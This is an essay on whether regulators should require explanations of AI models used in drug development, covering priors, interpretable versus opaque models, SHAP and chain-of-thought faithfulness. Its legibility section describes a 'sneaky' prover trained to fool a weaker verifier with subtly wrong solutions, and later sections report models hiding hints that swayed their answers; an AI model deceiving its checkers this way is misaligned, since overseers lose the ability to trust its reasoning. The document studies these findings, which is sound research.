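Good knowledge of a drug's mechanism can replace some trial data by justifying a higher prior, which is the chance before the trial that the drug works. If a trial has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real effect (its power) and the usual 2.5 per cent chance of passing a useless drug (α), a drug with a prior of 50 per cent is about 97 per cent likely to work after a positive result. A drug with a prior of 10 per cent is only 80 per cent likely to work after the same result. To make the second drug as credible as the first, the trial would need an α one-ninth as large with the same power, and therefore more patients.

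Knowing the mechanism can't replace all clinical evidence. According to McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies*, the FDA says it has not created a new approval pathway and that the legal standards still apply. The pharmacoepidemiology society ISPE (2026) objected that the February draft assumes there are good data on untreated patients and doesn't make clear which comparisons with them are acceptable. A prior based on a mechanism can also be badly wrong, as it was for beta-carotene and lung cancer.

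### Why a drug's mechanism doesn't explain a model

The plausible mechanism framework is not a precedent for requiring explanations of AI models. If a model designed a gene-editing therapy, the sponsor would have to show that the targeted gene is faulty, that the edit took place and that patients improved. It could show all this without knowing why the model preferred one design to another.

An interpretable model does not reveal a biological mechanism by itself. Caruana and colleagues warn that their pneumonia model is based on correlation, and that adding or removing other features would change some of its graphs. Doctors can see exactly how the model uses asthma, but they need outside medical knowledge to explain why asthma patients survived more often. A model explanation supports applying the model to new molecules only if someone also shows that the features the model uses are connected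 with the cause of the harm. Chemists can often do this for mutagenic impurities, but much less often for liver injury.

A sceptic could also argue that a toxicologist who knows the new ring forms a reactive product has reason to worry about compound X whatever the model did. The explanation adds only whether the prediction already took the ring into account, and a few tested compounds with the same ring would show this more reliably. The argument for explanation is therefore strongest when no such compounds exist, which is common for a new drug, but that is also when the explanation is hardest to check.

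### Explanations that lead to experiments

In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2023), Wong, Zheng and colleagues tested 39,312 compounds for their effect on *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infection, and on human cells. They trained neural networks on the results, then used the networks to rate about 12 million other compounds. A search procedure cut promising molecules down, piece by piece, to a fragment that the network still rated as active. Molecules that shared a fragment formed a possible new class of antibiotics. The team tested 283 compounds in the laboratory, and a compound from one class reduced mouse infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant form of the bacterium.

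A ranked list would have shown chemists which molecules to buy, but the fragments also suggested which part of a molecule to keep while changing the rest. Chemists can test such a suggestion by making molecules with and without the fragment. If the experiments confirm that the fragment matters for killing bacteria, chemists can use it even if it doesn't perfectly describe the network's calculation.

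Searches using opaque models have also found antibiotics. In 2020, some of the same researchers reported halicin, which a neural network had identified without indicating a chemical fragment that explained the prediction. An explanation may make such a search more productive, but it isn't essential.

Enterololin is an even less straightforward example for the explanation view, although people may cite it. *Discovery and artificial intelligence-guided mechanistic elucidation of a narrow-spectrum antibiotic* (Catacutan et al., 2025) describes the compound, which acts against a family of gut bacteria that includes *E. coli* and largely spares other gut bacteria. To find out how it works, the researchers used DiffDock, an AI model that predicts how a small molecule fits onto a protein. DiffDock predicted that enterololin binds to LolCDE, a group of proteins that moves fatty proteins towards the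 bacterium's outer membrane. The researchers then bred resistant bacteria and found that most of the mutations were in the genes for LolCDE. Further experiments supported the prediction.

DiffDock produced a hypothesis about the drug's mechanism of action. Nobody had to explain how the model arrived at it, because experiments on bacteria could show whether it was right. The case shows how useful it can be to explain how a drug works, even though the model's own reasoning may matter little once an experiment can test its output.

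Both studies come from drug discovery, which the FDA's draft guidance does not cover. They give a company good reasons to use explanation methods, but they give a regulator a reason to require them only if an explanation would lead to a test that nobody would otherwise have run. For example, if the liver model cleared compound X mainly because of the low proposed dose, a reviewer could ask whether the drug builds up in the liver when people take it every day.

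### Rudin's argument for models that people can check

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case for a stricter rule in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions...* (2019). She doubts that post hoc explanations are reliable enough, and wants people to use models that don't need them instead of opaque ones.

Much of her argument is about who is harmed by a mistake. COMPAS, a commercial program used in American courts, estimates the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. It uses a long questionnaire, and its owner keeps the formula secret. If a clerk enters one answer wrongly, the defendant may spend longer in prison and be unable to show that the score is wrong. The defendant suffers from the errors of a secret formula that earns the company money. With a short scoring rule, the defendant or a lawyer could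 recalculate the score.

Rudin proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs equally well. She also suggests a milder rule that would require anyone offering an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. She thinks interpretable models are often just as accurate, so neither rule would sacrifice much accuracy. The EMA comes close to her first proposal by requiring sponsors to show that interpretable models are unsatisfactory.

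The FDA's example of Drug A, where a model determines which trial participants can go home after dosing, shows how the argument applies to medicines. Suppose a laboratory misplaces a decimal point in one participant's blood result. If the model is a short list of points for age, kidney function and two blood values, the trial doctor may notice that the total is based on an impossible number. A doctor who sees only the words "low risk" will not see that number and will send the participant home.

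A working copy of an opaque model would solve part of this problem, since the doctor could enter the correct value and see whether the verdict changes. But the doctor first has to suspect that the original value is wrong. A simple check that flags impossible laboratory results would help, and it needs no explanation of the model. Errors of judgement are harder to contest this way. If the model ignores another medicine the participant takes, rerunning it won't show the doctor the omission, but a list of points will.

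Rudin's rule is less helpful where no interpretable model performs nearly as well as the black box. AIM-NASH, the liver-biopsy tool that both agencies have accepted, analyzes millions of pixels, which no short scoring rule could do. Drug review also differs from sentencing because a sponsor can often test a drug, and sometimes the model's outputs, before anyone relies on them, while courts don't run controlled experiments to check predictions about a defendant. Her argument is strongest where a model uses a modest number of understandable measurements to make decisions about individual people and a wrong decision is hard to reverse.

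### Whether people can use what they cannot interpret

Carter, a computational biologist, writes about discoveries rather than decisions. He starts from chess, where players trust programs that plainly play better than they do, even though they can't follow the programs' moves. He expects AI systems to do much of science in a similar way, and to develop concepts that don't match human ones, especially once they work mainly with each other. He worries that people will not understand what these systems produce, which he treats as a separate problem from seeing inside a neural network.

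Carter's central claim is that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed", because a discovery has to pass through laboratories, hospitals and regulators before it helps anyone. He wants to address this without slowing AI research, and proposes a "translation layer", software that would put findings from AI science into terms that human researchers can evaluate. He also wants new places to store AI-generated findings, and tools to track how the ideas of AI research communities drift away from human ones.

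Medicine has many counterexamples to the central claim if "interpreted" means that someone knows the mechanism. Doctors gave general anaesthetics for more than a century without an agreed account of how they cause unconsciousness. Lithium and metformin are also counterexamples. Carter raises metformin himself, and answers that it came out of a long series of human efforts, from herbal medicine through chemical purification and animal studies to clinical trials.

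That answer weakens the claim it is meant to support. If metformin became usable because people purified it, tested it and learned what it did to patients, then a record of experiments was enough, and a molecule proposed by an AI system could acquire such a record too. Early researchers may have used the herbal history to decide where to look, but present-day reviewers don't depend on it.

A weaker version of the claim is surely right. Nobody can use a drug without knowing what the molecule is, how to make it, how much to give and to whom. If a company could not state a finding in those terms, it would never reach a trial. But this requires only a clear result and good evidence, which people on both sides of the dispute already demand.

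Carter is more convincing when he fears that useful discoveries will be buried in more AI-generated output than any institution can read. Trials are slow and expensive, so companies can test only a small share of the molecules that models propose, and they may pass over a good one if nobody can see why it is worth testing. An explanation could help them choose, but so could a model's strong record of predicting which molecules will succeed. Chess players came to trust their programs because of such a record. Carter's fear is also still a forecast. His example of AI systems drifting away from human language is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where some of them stopped using English, and he admits that it is closer to "AI slop" than to science.

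A translation layer would also need checking, because the reviewer would be reading the translation rather than the finding. Suppose an AI system proposes a molecule for heart failure, and the layer's explanation is that the molecule blocks a particular enzyme. A laboratory can test that. If the explanation is that the molecule "restores balance in the heart muscle", a cardiologist may understand it easily, but a laboratory would not know what to measure.

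## What explanation costs in performance

Rudin's rules would do medicine little harm if interpretable models usually perform about as well as opaque ones. The effect on accuracy depends on how a sponsor makes a model easier to explain, although people who oppose requiring explanations often argue that accuracy has to suffer. The sponsor can use a simpler model, train a capable model to write answers that people can check, or leave the model alone and produce an explanation afterwards. The first two may make the answers worse. The third doesn't change the answers, and its main risk is that the explanation may be wrong.

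### Using a simpler model

Rudin's claim is mainly about tabular data whose columns are meaningful measurements, such as age, dose and blood values. Clinical comparisons give it some support. The interpretable pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues built in 2015 had an AUC of about 0.86, while a random forest, which averages many decision trees and is hard to follow, had about 0.85. In predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, their interpretable model and the best opaque one both scored about 0.78.

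More recent work on general tabular data has found similar results. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the explainable boosting machine, the same type of model as the pneumonia model, as competitive with random forests and with XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up the results of many small decision trees. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable, which matched XGBoost on two datasets and did slightly worse on four others. It also beat older interpretable models on nearly every dataset, so part of the performance gap that people attribute to interpretability may come from comparing new opaque models with old interpretable ones.

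XGBoost may no longer be the right comparison, though. TabPFN is a large neural network trained in advance on many other tables. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), it scored an average of 0.854 over 49 datasets, against 0.828 for XGBoost (95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, 0.010 to 0.047). *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) calls its processing opaque, in contrast to traditional tabular models. An interpretable model that only matches XGBoost would therefore probably score 0.02 to 0.03 lower than TabPFN. That comparison is indirect, and the gap could be larger or smaller for a particular problem such as liver injury.

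For molecules, the best evidence comes from tools that predict Ames test results. Rule-based tools did at least as well as statistical ones on strong mutagens, and the deep network from Honma's institute found no more mutagens than older tools. AmesNet's figures are better, though not directly comparable, and may mean that a performance gap is now opening between explainable and opaque models. The gap could be wider for liver injury, which chemists understand less well than DNA damage.

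The accuracy gap between interpretable and opaque models is clearly real for images, such as the liver biopsies that AIM-NASH grades. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) reports a similar pattern in banking, where lenders still use simple scorecards because auditors can check them easily, though the scorecards may lose accuracy on complex data with many variables. The 20 finance professionals interviewed for the paper treated accuracy as a precondition for using a model. The paper also cites other work in which some interpretable finance models lose very little accuracy.

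A measured performance gap can also overstate what a sponsor would lose by using an interpretable model, because part of an opaque model's score may come from shortcuts, as it did for the COVID-19 networks. An interpretable model might score lower on the same test because it could not use those shortcuts, or because its developers saw and removed them. The EMA's condition that interpretable models be "unsatisfactory" therefore makes most sense if the sponsor compares the models on new data that resemble the intended use.

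### Training a model to write answers that people can check

A language model that analyses trial data has no simple substitute, but a developer can train it to present its answers more clearly. In the best-known experiment on this, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used grade-school maths problems with known answers (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). A large language model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether each was correct. In the main experiments, training the verifier used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the prover, so the verifier stood in for a person checking the work of a more capable system.

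Training ran in rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The researchers collected correct and incorrect solutions from the prover and trained the verifier to score the correct ones higher.
2. They then trained the prover by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. A prompt gave it one of two roles. The "helpful" prover earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that convinced it.
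3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data, so that a trick that had worked once would stop working, and began the next round with fresh copies of both models.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the work, includes a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The father is 45. In a sneaky solution from the first round, 9 times 5 is given as 36. In one from the third round, the arithmetic is correct but Shawna is five times as old as Aliya, an error that is easier to overlook.

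For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained another copy of the prover only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose sharply, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

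The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy for people to judge as the original model's, but its accuracy rose only half as much as that of a prover trained only to be correct. This lost accuracy is called the "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60 per cent for the helpful prover and 80 per cent for the one trained only to be correct.

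A 20-point loss of accuracy would be hard to accept in a drug application, but the experiment probably overstates the loss because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to present it. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way and training a second to rewrite the solution for a reader. Kim and Lee tried this with small models. Their solver got 57.0 per cent of problems right, and 56.9 per cent were still right after a "translator" rewrote the solutions. A prover trained in the original way got 22.3 per cent right.

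Using a separate translator avoids the loss in performance, but the reader learns less. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the same answer as the solver, even if it doesn't describe how the solver got there. Translations met this standard 99.8 per cent of the time, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check. Like the paragraph of chemistry about compound X, a translation gives the reader an argument to check but doesn't explain the model. Kirchner and colleagues' method also lets a reader verify a solution without knowing how the prover reasoned. People who favour disclosing evidence and uncertainty can therefore support this kind of training as much as those who favour a full explanation of the model.

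How well the method would work outside school maths is uncertain. It needs many problems with known answers, but a sponsor has few compounds with well-established effects on the human liver. Training also became unstable when the verifier was much smaller still, and when it was as large as the prover, the solutions were hard for people to read. Training produced a model that was good at making subtle mistakes, and people seemed to get worse at spotting them over the rounds, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design flaws.

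### Whether better models write less readable reasoning

Many newer language models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers usually train them on whether the final answer is right. This resembles the training that made the maths solutions unintelligible. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) examined 14 such models. Three of them, DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave a coherent answer. Claude models' reasoning was more readable. Larger models tended to produce less readable reasoning than smaller ones trained the same way, and harder questions also made the reasoning less readable.

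It is less clear whether the models need the unreadable parts. When the researchers cut off the reasoning at a threshold of legibility, accuracy fell by 53 per cent, which suggests that those parts contribute to the answer. But the experiment does not show how much accuracy a model would lose if it were trained to reason readably. Removing steps can make answers worse however the steps are worded, and a model trained to write clearly might have put the same steps into plain words. A contributor to *The unintelligibility is ours*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thinks that the odd wording of OpenAI's o3 is mostly drift, which happened because nothing in its training rewarded ordinary English. On this view, making o3's reasoning readable should have little effect on its performance.

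*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a small, direct test of how readability affects performance. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese, so when DeepSeek trained R1 it added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a trial on a smaller model, this reward left maths scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. Consistent language is only a small part of readability, and the published R1 still wrote illegible passages, so the test doesn't show how much performance would fall if the rest were made readable too.

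Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether weaker models could follow a stronger model's reasoning, which is closer to what a reviewer needs. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 openly available models, on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. They then gave weaker models longer and longer pieces of each chain and recorded how often those models could finish the problem, since a weaker model gets stuck when the stronger one skips steps.

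More accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to weaker ones, but the correlation was only −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, got 81 per cent of the questions right and came second to last on usefulness. Magistral-Small came last, although it got only 62 per cent right. Kimi-K2-Thinking got 70 per cent right and came first, so a model can be both capable and easy to follow. These figures don't show how much accuracy GPT-OSS-120B would lose if its developers trained it to include the missing steps. The readers were small language models, and a toxicologist might have trouble with different things.

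Roytburg and colleagues left out the leading commercial models of the time because their makers released only summaries of the reasoning. A sponsor that licensed such a model could not give the reviewer the original chain of thought, however readable it might be.

### Producing an explanation afterwards

A post hoc method such as SHAP does not affect accuracy, because the model has already made its prediction, but it does take computing time. An exact SHAP calculation considers every combination of inputs, about 1,000 for 10 inputs and about a billion for 30, so most software uses approximations. Evite and colleagues note that computing time can be a serious obstacle in fraud detection, where a bank needs an answer immediately. A reviewer who has six to ten months can wait for the calculation. The sponsor's staff still have to prepare the explanation and the reviewer has to read it, and they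 could have spent that time testing the model.

Computing time alone would not stop a regulator from requiring post hoc explanations for every model, but these explanations may describe the model wrongly, which matters more to a reviewer. Researchers have tested how often explanations describe the model accurately, and a recent proof addresses whether one could ever be completely accurate.

### The proof that four conditions conflict

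Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four conditions cannot all hold:

- The model works in a complex environment, where no short program could produce the right outputs from the inputs.
- The model performs well.
- People can interpret the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful, so that anyone could use it to calculate the model's probability for every possible output as precisely as they liked.

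They do not try to define interpretability. They assume only that an interpretable explanation must be short, because people can read and remember only so much. This makes the proof possible, since showing that no short explanation exists also rules out an interpretable one. For a given input *x* and correct output *y*, they show that

−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Here Q(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct output, so the first term is small for a good model. The explanation *e* has |e| characters, each taking up to *L* bits. C(y|x), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces the output from the input. The constant *c* does not depend on the model.

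The idea behind the inequality is that someone with a completely faithful explanation can reconstruct all the model's probabilities and then pick out the correct output with a short code. The code can be short because a good model makes the correct output likely, and likely outputs can have short codes. Together, the explanation and the code amount to a program that produces the output, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest such program. If that program is 10,000 bits long and the code is 2,000, the explanation must be at least about 8,000.

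This is an obstacle to a full mechanistic explanation of a large language model. Suzuki and Wang point out that the result also covers a model's internal states, if one counts them as part of its output. The code and parameters of an openly available model are a complete explanation of it, but nobody could read them. Even compressed, a small model with 7 billion parameters contains about 56 billion bits. A person reading at an ordinary speed, without sleep, gets through about 4 billion bits a year.

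The proof is a much weaker argument against requiring an explanation of a toxicity model. A program can always print the output directly, so C(y|x) is never much greater than the output's length. If the liver model outputs only yes or no, the inequality sets practically no minimum length for the explanation. Even its predictions for 1,000 compounds take only 1,000 bits, or about 143 characters of plain English text. The theorem doesn't show that a good explanation of the liver model is impossible to find, though it may be.

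Nobody can calculate the complexity of a real environment either, as Suzuki and Wang acknowledge. They hypothesize that it is high for the tasks language models do, based partly on the poor text that earlier, simpler programs wrote. The proof also sets no limit on nearly faithful explanations, which are of most practical interest.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should assume explanations will be incomplete and ask for the parts that matter to the decision. For compound X, a sponsor might show which features of the molecule lowered the predicted risk without accounting for everything else the model does. A sponsor can also replace the complex model with a simpler one and accept some loss of performance. Current rules are compatible with this, since neither the FDA nor the EMA asks for completely faithful explanations.

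### How many errors an explanation has to catch

A less accurate model can still lead to better decisions if its explanations help reviewers find its mistakes. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 compounds are toxic, and an opaque model misses 10 of them while an interpretable one misses 14. If reviewers accept every verdict, the interpretable model lets through four more toxic compounds. To let through fewer, its explanations would have to help reviewers catch at least five more misses than they would catch with the opaque model.

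Suppose that reviewers can catch some of the interpretable model's misses by reading its explanations, and none of the opaque model's. They need to catch four of the 14, or about 29 per cent, to make the two equal. More generally, if the interpretable model misses *m* compounds, the opaque one misses *n*, and reviewers catch a share *s* of the opaque model's misses, then the share they must catch of the interpretable model's misses is:

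break-even share = 1 − (n/m)(1 − s)

Assuming that reviewers catch none of the opaque model's misses favors the interpretable model, because a toxicologist can compare any cleared compound with similar tested ones, whichever model cleared it. The table shows how the break-even share changes if reviewers catch some of the opaque model's 10 misses.

| Toxic compounds the interpretable model misses | Reviewers catch none of the opaque model's misses | Reviewers catch 2 of the 10 | Reviewers catch 5 of the 10 |
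|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9% | 27% | 55% |
| 14 | 29% | 43% | 64% |
| 20 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 30 | 67% | 73% | 83% |

Interpretable models are often only slightly less accurate on tabular data, so their explanations need to help reviewers only a little to make up the difference. But if an interpretable model misses twice as many toxic compounds as a more accurate one, reviewers would have to catch at least half of its misses to close the gap, which is a lot to expect when they are reading explanations of predictions that look reasonable. Finding out how often reviewers catch such errors requires experiments.

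The calculation also leaves out false alarms. Suppose each model wrongly flags 100 of the 900 harmless compounds and clears the other 800. The interpretable model then clears 814 compounds, 14 of them toxic. Reviewers don't know which 14, so they will also overrule some correct verdicts. If they overrule 5 per cent of the 800, the sponsor has to run 40 unnecessary tests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm:

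| One miss is as bad as | Misses that reviewers must catch to break even |
|---|---|
| 40 false alarms | 5 of 14 (36%) |
| 20 false alarms | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| 10 false alarms | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| 4 false alarms | 14 of 14 (100%) |

Failing to flag a drug that could cause liver failure is surely worse than running 40 extra laboratory tests, so false alarms would hardly change the result in that case. They could determine the result if the model is used to screen early candidates.

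Reviewers would also have to pick out toxic compounds much better than chance. The FDA's experts overruled 2.1 per cent of clearances for impurities. At that rate, reviewers would reject about 17 of the 814 cleared compounds, and four of those 17 would have to be toxic for the interpretable model to break even. Seventeen compounds picked at random would include 0.3 toxic ones on average.

Knowing the reason for an alert helped experts dismiss a false one for the aromatic amide, but a plausible explanation might also persuade reviewers to dismiss a correct alert. If they dismissed correct alerts for three of the 86 toxic compounds the interpretable model flagged, they would need to catch seven of the 14 it missed instead of four.

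The gap of four compounds may be due to chance. Suppose both models miss six of the toxic compounds, only the interpretable model misses another eight, and only the opaque model misses another four. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as eight to four about 39 per cent of the time. A sponsor would need a larger test to show the EMA that the interpretable model was unsatisfactory.

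Given the same numbers, the sponsor probably doesn't have to choose between the two models. If it tests every compound that either model flags, only the six that both models miss will get through. That is fewer than the opaque model misses alone, and nobody has to spot an error by reading an explanation. Testing this way would produce up to 100 more false alarms, depending on how much the two models' mistakes overlap. ICH M7 pairs two models in much the same way.

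## Whether explanations are true of the model

An explanation can help a reviewer catch a model's misses only if it describes the model correctly. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes what determined the output. How plausible it sounds is not a reliable guide to its faithfulness.

Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing a factor the explanation cites and checking whether the model's output changes. If the liver model supposedly cleared compound X because of a certain ring, the prediction should change for a similar molecule without the ring. How much the test can show depends on the type of explanation, which may be scores for the model's inputs, a language model's reasoning text or a diagram of the network's internal parts.

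### How SHAP divides up a prediction

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the model's input features, and the payoff is the difference between the prediction being explained and the model's average prediction.

Suppose a liver model uses only two features, and that the four combinations are equally common. It predicts these risks:

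| | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Low solubility in fat | 4% | 6% |
| High solubility in fat | 10% | 20% |

The average predicted risk is 10 per cent. Compound X has low solubility and a low dose, and its predicted risk is 4 per cent. SHAP divides this reduction of 6 percentage points between the two features by revealing them one at a time. The average predicted risk is 5 per cent for compounds with low solubility and 7 per cent for those with a low dose.

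| Order | Credit to solubility | Credit to dose |
|---|---|---|
| Solubility first | 10 to 5, so −5 | 5 to 4, so −1 |
| Dose first | 7 to 4, so −3 | 10 to 7, so −3 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | −4 | −2 |

With *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known.

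The scores always add up to the whole difference, so they look like a complete account. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example of how they can mislead. A model has two features, each 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when it is 1. The average output is 0.75.

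When both features are 1, revealing the first feature moves the expected output from 0.75 to 1 if it comes first, and from 1.25 to 1 if it comes second. These changes cancel, so its score is 0. Revealing the second feature moves the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25 if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.25. SHAP therefore gives all the credit to the second feature, even though the first had fixed the output and the second could not have changed it.

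The arithmetic is correct, but it measures average changes, and a reviewer probably wants to know which feature determined this output. Létoffé and colleagues prefer a logical definition, the smallest set of features whose values guarantee the output. In this case, that set contains only the first feature. The example shows that a reviewer can't take a SHAP score of zero to mean that a feature was irrelevant. It doesn't show how often SHAP misleads in practice, because they built it to make a point.

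### Implausible inputs and shared credit

A model normally needs a value for every feature, so SHAP software has to fill in the ones it treats as unknown. The choice matters when features are correlated. Suppose a second liver model uses only solubility, predicting a 4 per cent risk when it is low and 16 per cent when it is high. The two groups are equally common, and every compound with low solubility also has a low dose, while every compound with high solubility has a high one. For compound X, the scores depend on how the software fills the gap:

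| Where the software takes the missing value from | Credit to solubility | Credit to dose |
|---|---|---|
| All compounds | −6 | 0 |
| Only compounds that match X on the known feature | −3 | −3 |

The first method correctly shows that the model does not use the dose. To do this, the software ran the model on compounds with a low dose and high solubility, which do not exist. That did no harm here because the model is so simple, but a neural network may give strange outputs for inputs unlike any in its training data, and the scores will then partly describe those outputs. The second method uses only realistic compounds but gives half the credit to a feature that the model never uses. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two methods agree only when the features are independent.

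Features of molecules are rarely independent. For instance, heavier molecules tend to have more atoms and more rings. SHAP may split the credit between two correlated features, or even give one a positive score and the other a negative one, according to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025). A toxicologist could easily mistake these scores for real chemical effects.

The version people find easiest to read may not be the most reliable. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated one variant of SHAP the clearest. That variant fills in each missing feature separately, as if all features were independent, which produces even more impossible combinations of feature values.

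LIME has a similar problem, because someone has to decide how much its altered copies of the input may differ from the original. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that explaining one prediction takes 5,000 extra queries with LIME's usual settings and 500 with SHAP's. Both methods rely on the model treating altered inputs as it treats real ones.

Rawal and colleagues propose a rival method, which scores a feature by how much knowing its value helps someone guess the model's output. They compared it with SHAP on a model's prediction that one person had a 23.5 per cent chance of diabetes. Both methods ranked blood glucose as the most important feature, but the person's age, 30, raised the prediction according to SHAP and lowered it according to the rival method. Both results may be correct, because the methods define importance differently. Even established methods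 often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the features are in the same order.

Sarpong and Commey want anyone who reports such scores to state the choices behind them, and they offer a ten-item checklist. Stating them would help a reviewer understand the scores, but wouldn't show whether the model relies on the feature. Swapping the letter markers on the COVID-19 X-rays is a better example of how to check that. A sponsor that attributes compound X's low risk to its ring could run the model on real molecules that differ from X mainly in the ring. If the prediction hardly changes, the score was misleading.

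### Planting a hint in the question

A chain of thought is harder to test, because it consists of statements instead of scores. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for a faithful one:

- Each step matters, so replacing it with its opposite would affect the answer.
- The answer really depends on the steps, and the model did not settle it some other way.
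- The text includes every factor that was critical to the answer.
- The steps follow the relevant standards of reasoning, such as logic. (Barez and colleagues apply this one less strictly, since a model may really have reasoned badly.)

The best-known test checks whether a model's explanation leaves out something that influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. They used six types of hint, such as a remark that an expert favours an answer, or an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so only 25 per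 cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the detail in an explanation was not evidence that it was faithful.

Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where using a hint earned a reward. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models, most of them newer, with 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7 per cent of these. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not consistently higher for larger models.

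DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in the original test and 74.8 per cent in Young's. The higher score does not establish that models have become more faithful, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was broader, and the supplier may have updated the model. The choice of judge alone makes a large difference. A second scoring method put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent and raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent. A sponsor that reports a single "faithfulness rate" for its language model tells a reviewer little unless it also gives the hints and the scoring method.

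How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged an answer key obtained without authorisation 79.4 per cent of the time, but a claim that they had given the same answer before only 35.5 per cent of the time. This is a problem for drug review, where a worrying influence is more likely to be an ordinary remark than a stolen answer key. For example, a sponsor's prompt might mention that the company expects no liver problems. A reviewer with access to the model could test the effect of that sentence by running the analysis with and without it, and would not need to trust the reasoning text.

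In Young's rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A sponsor that files only the final answer and its justification may leave out the only passage that would have alerted the reviewer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test treats an explanation as false when it is only incomplete, as any short text must be. Under other tests, many of the chains it labelled unfaithful counted as faithful, including more than half for some models. When the researchers allowed more computation per question, models mentioned the hint more often, in up to 90 per cent of cases in some settings. They also found that a hint could affect the answer through the written steps even when those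 steps never mentioned it.

The objection is a good reason not to dismiss chains of thought as fiction, but a reviewer still can't check a factor that the text omits, whatever the reason.

### Medical reasoning that ignores the question

Results on medical questions are worse, though most of the models tested were small or older. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinically important details in exam questions. For example, they asked Llama-3.1-8B which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, then asked the same about chronic mountain sickness. The second time, its chain of thought still discussed the acute illness, and it gave the same answer. Across the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, 72.9 per cent of such edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer.

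An unchanged answer is not in itself a fault, since two clinicians who reviewed 197 edited questions found the original answer still defensible for 98.5 per cent of them. The concern is that the reasoning did not reflect the edit. The models' answers to these questions also depended little on the written reasoning. When Xu and colleagues corrupted the chains of thought directly, accuracy stayed about the same, and the models did no worse when asked to answer without any reasoning.

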